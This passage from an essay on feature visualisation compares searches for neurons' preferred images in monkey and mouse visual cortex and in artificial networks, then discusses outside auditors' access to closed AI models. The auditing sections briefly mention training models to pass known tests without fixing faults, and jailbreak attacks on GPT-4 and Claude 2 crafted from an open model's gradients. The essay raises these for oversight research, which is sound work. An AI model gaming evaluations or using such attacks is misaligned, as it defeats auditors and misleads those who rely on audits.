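| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The growing success of the object generator fits a progression from simple to complex features. But Wang and Ponce conclude that many of the later neurons respond to local patterns that both generators can produce, rather than to whole objects.

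### Searching a model of the neuron

Another way to get gradients is to train an artificial network to imitate the neuron, then compute the network's gradients. Walker and Sinz (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this for the first visual area of mice. On the first day, they showed 5,000 natural images to each of five mice and recorded the responses of more than 2,000 neurons per mouse. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict these responses and used gradient ascent to compute an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. On later days, they showed the computed images to the same mice.

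In the mouse used for the closest comparisons, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their computed image than to the best Gabor pattern, the soft-edged stripes that textbooks associate with this area. The difference was statistically significant for 93 of them. The computed images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, so even at the first stage of the mouse's visual cortex, many neurons seem to respond best to something more complex than a plain edge.

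In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) report a similar result for macaque V4, where the computed images pushed activity beyond naturally occurring levels. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, the model of each recording site predicted the site's responses from AlexNet's internal activations.

Xiao and Kreiman compare searching an imitation of the neuron with searching the neuron directly. A researcher can query an imitation as often as necessary and search it efficiently, but it may be wrong about images unlike those it was trained on. A direct search avoids that risk because every score comes from the real neuron. Walker and Sinz's result is convincing because they addressed the risk by testing their images in the living brain.

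For a closed AI model, this approach is limited by the data available to train the imitation. An imitation trained on one neuron's activations can help find that neuron's preferred pattern. But one trained only on the model's outputs may predict them perfectly and still have its edge detectors in a different layer from the model's, as with networks A and B.

### Who can look inside

Developers have full access to their own models, but everyone else depends on what the developer releases. This has shaped what researchers know about layers. Researchers have examined AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet thoroughly partly because anyone can download the weights, and the same is true of CLIP, DINOv3, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Anthropic does not publish the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements of its residual stream without the company's help.

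Some of the methods need more than open weights. Finding out when features appeared requires copies of the model saved during training. Without the training data, it can be hard to explain an odd feature. For example, GoogLeNet's use of finger detectors to recognise a tench makes sense only once you have seen its training photographs.

Remote access is a middle option between open weights and access to outputs alone. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and runs analyses that outsiders send in. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if outsiders can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. They also describe a proposal in which researchers develop their analyses on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs the finished analyses on the real ones.

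It is hard to show a model's workings without revealing its weights. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing the products of weights and activations, which researchers use to trace circuits, could let someone reconstruct the weights. For example, if the product is 1.5 and the activation is 3, the weight must be 0.5. Gradients can reveal weights too. For an active edge neuron in the first layer, the gradients of its activation with respect to the pixels are its weights, and an outsider could estimate them from activations by changing one pixel at a time. Deeper layers are harder to reconstruct, but a tool that exposes enough for every method in the table can't keep the weights completely secret.

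### The dispute over access for auditors

The access a method needs now matters in practice because governments and companies increasingly rely on outside audits of AI systems. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, the publicly known external audits of leading proprietary models had used black-box access and limited documentation.

One argument for more access is that a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Queries also depend on what the auditor thinks to ask, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. With access to internals, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, trace a failure to a particular component, and fine-tune the model to see whether it still has a dormant harmful ability.

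One example concerns a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can collect answers and check them for bias. With access to activations, an auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether the user had mentioned being conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, this would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers, although a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. If it succeeded, the auditor would still not know whether the model uses the information.

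Developers have several reasons to refuse access. Auditors might leak trade secrets, or weights that other people could misuse. An audit could also expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or make it legally liable. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there will always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. It is at least plausible for performance, which can be measured from outputs, but it can't be true of questions about where a network computes something.

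*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when auditors need more. It points out that black-box tests work for any kind of model, carry fewer risks than stronger access and measure how the system actually behaves. These advantages matter especially when an auditor wants to know whether a system treats people fairly or gives dangerous answers. Similarly, an auditor who only wants to know how often a classifier mistakes one animal for another doesn't need to find which parts of the model detect fur.

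Casper and colleagues answer the worry about leaks with precedents from other industries. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or sign confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk to about the level a company already accepts from its own employees. Their estimate seems reasonable for a small number of vetted auditors. But they also concede that nobody has yet designed remote access that is comprehensive, flexible and secure, and that companies might find it harder to enforce rules on visiting auditors than on their own staff. None of these measures removes a company's fear of what an audit might find, so Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires more.

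The weaknesses of feature visualisation are another reason to give auditors the model rather than pictures of it. An auditor who receives only pictures can't tell whether the pictures depend on the trained weights, or whether someone has altered the network to make them misleading. To check the pictures, the auditor needs to choose the neurons, test them on new images and repeat the analysis with randomised weights.

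### From open models to closed ones

Outsiders can't examine most closed models directly, so they have to rely on results from open ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's gradients to write a prompt, then trying it on the closed model. Open and closed models must therefore share some weaknesses, but this doesn't show that they share neurons or layers.

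Findings about simple features are the safest to generalise from one image network to another. Curve detectors, for example, appear in several networks with different designs. Features in late layers are much less predictable because they depend more on the training task. A closed model trained on unknown data could therefore differ from open models in its late layers, which people are most curious about.

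The depth of a feature is even harder to transfer from one network to another. Corresponding layers of a ResNet and a vision transformer lie at different relative depths, so a layer number from one network means little in another. If the developer doesn't reveal the architecture, outsiders don't know how many layers there are and can't calculate a neuron's theoretical receptive field.

Wang and Ponce's experiments show that even a well-studied substitute for the brain can be misleading. Before recording from monkeys, they ran the same two searches on neurons in convolutional networks. The texture generator produced higher activations in every layer they tested, including the final layer, which classifies objects. That result correctly predicted the preference for textures in the earlier visual areas V1 and V4. But in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later area, the two generators ended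 up about equally effective, which only recordings from the monkeys could reveal.
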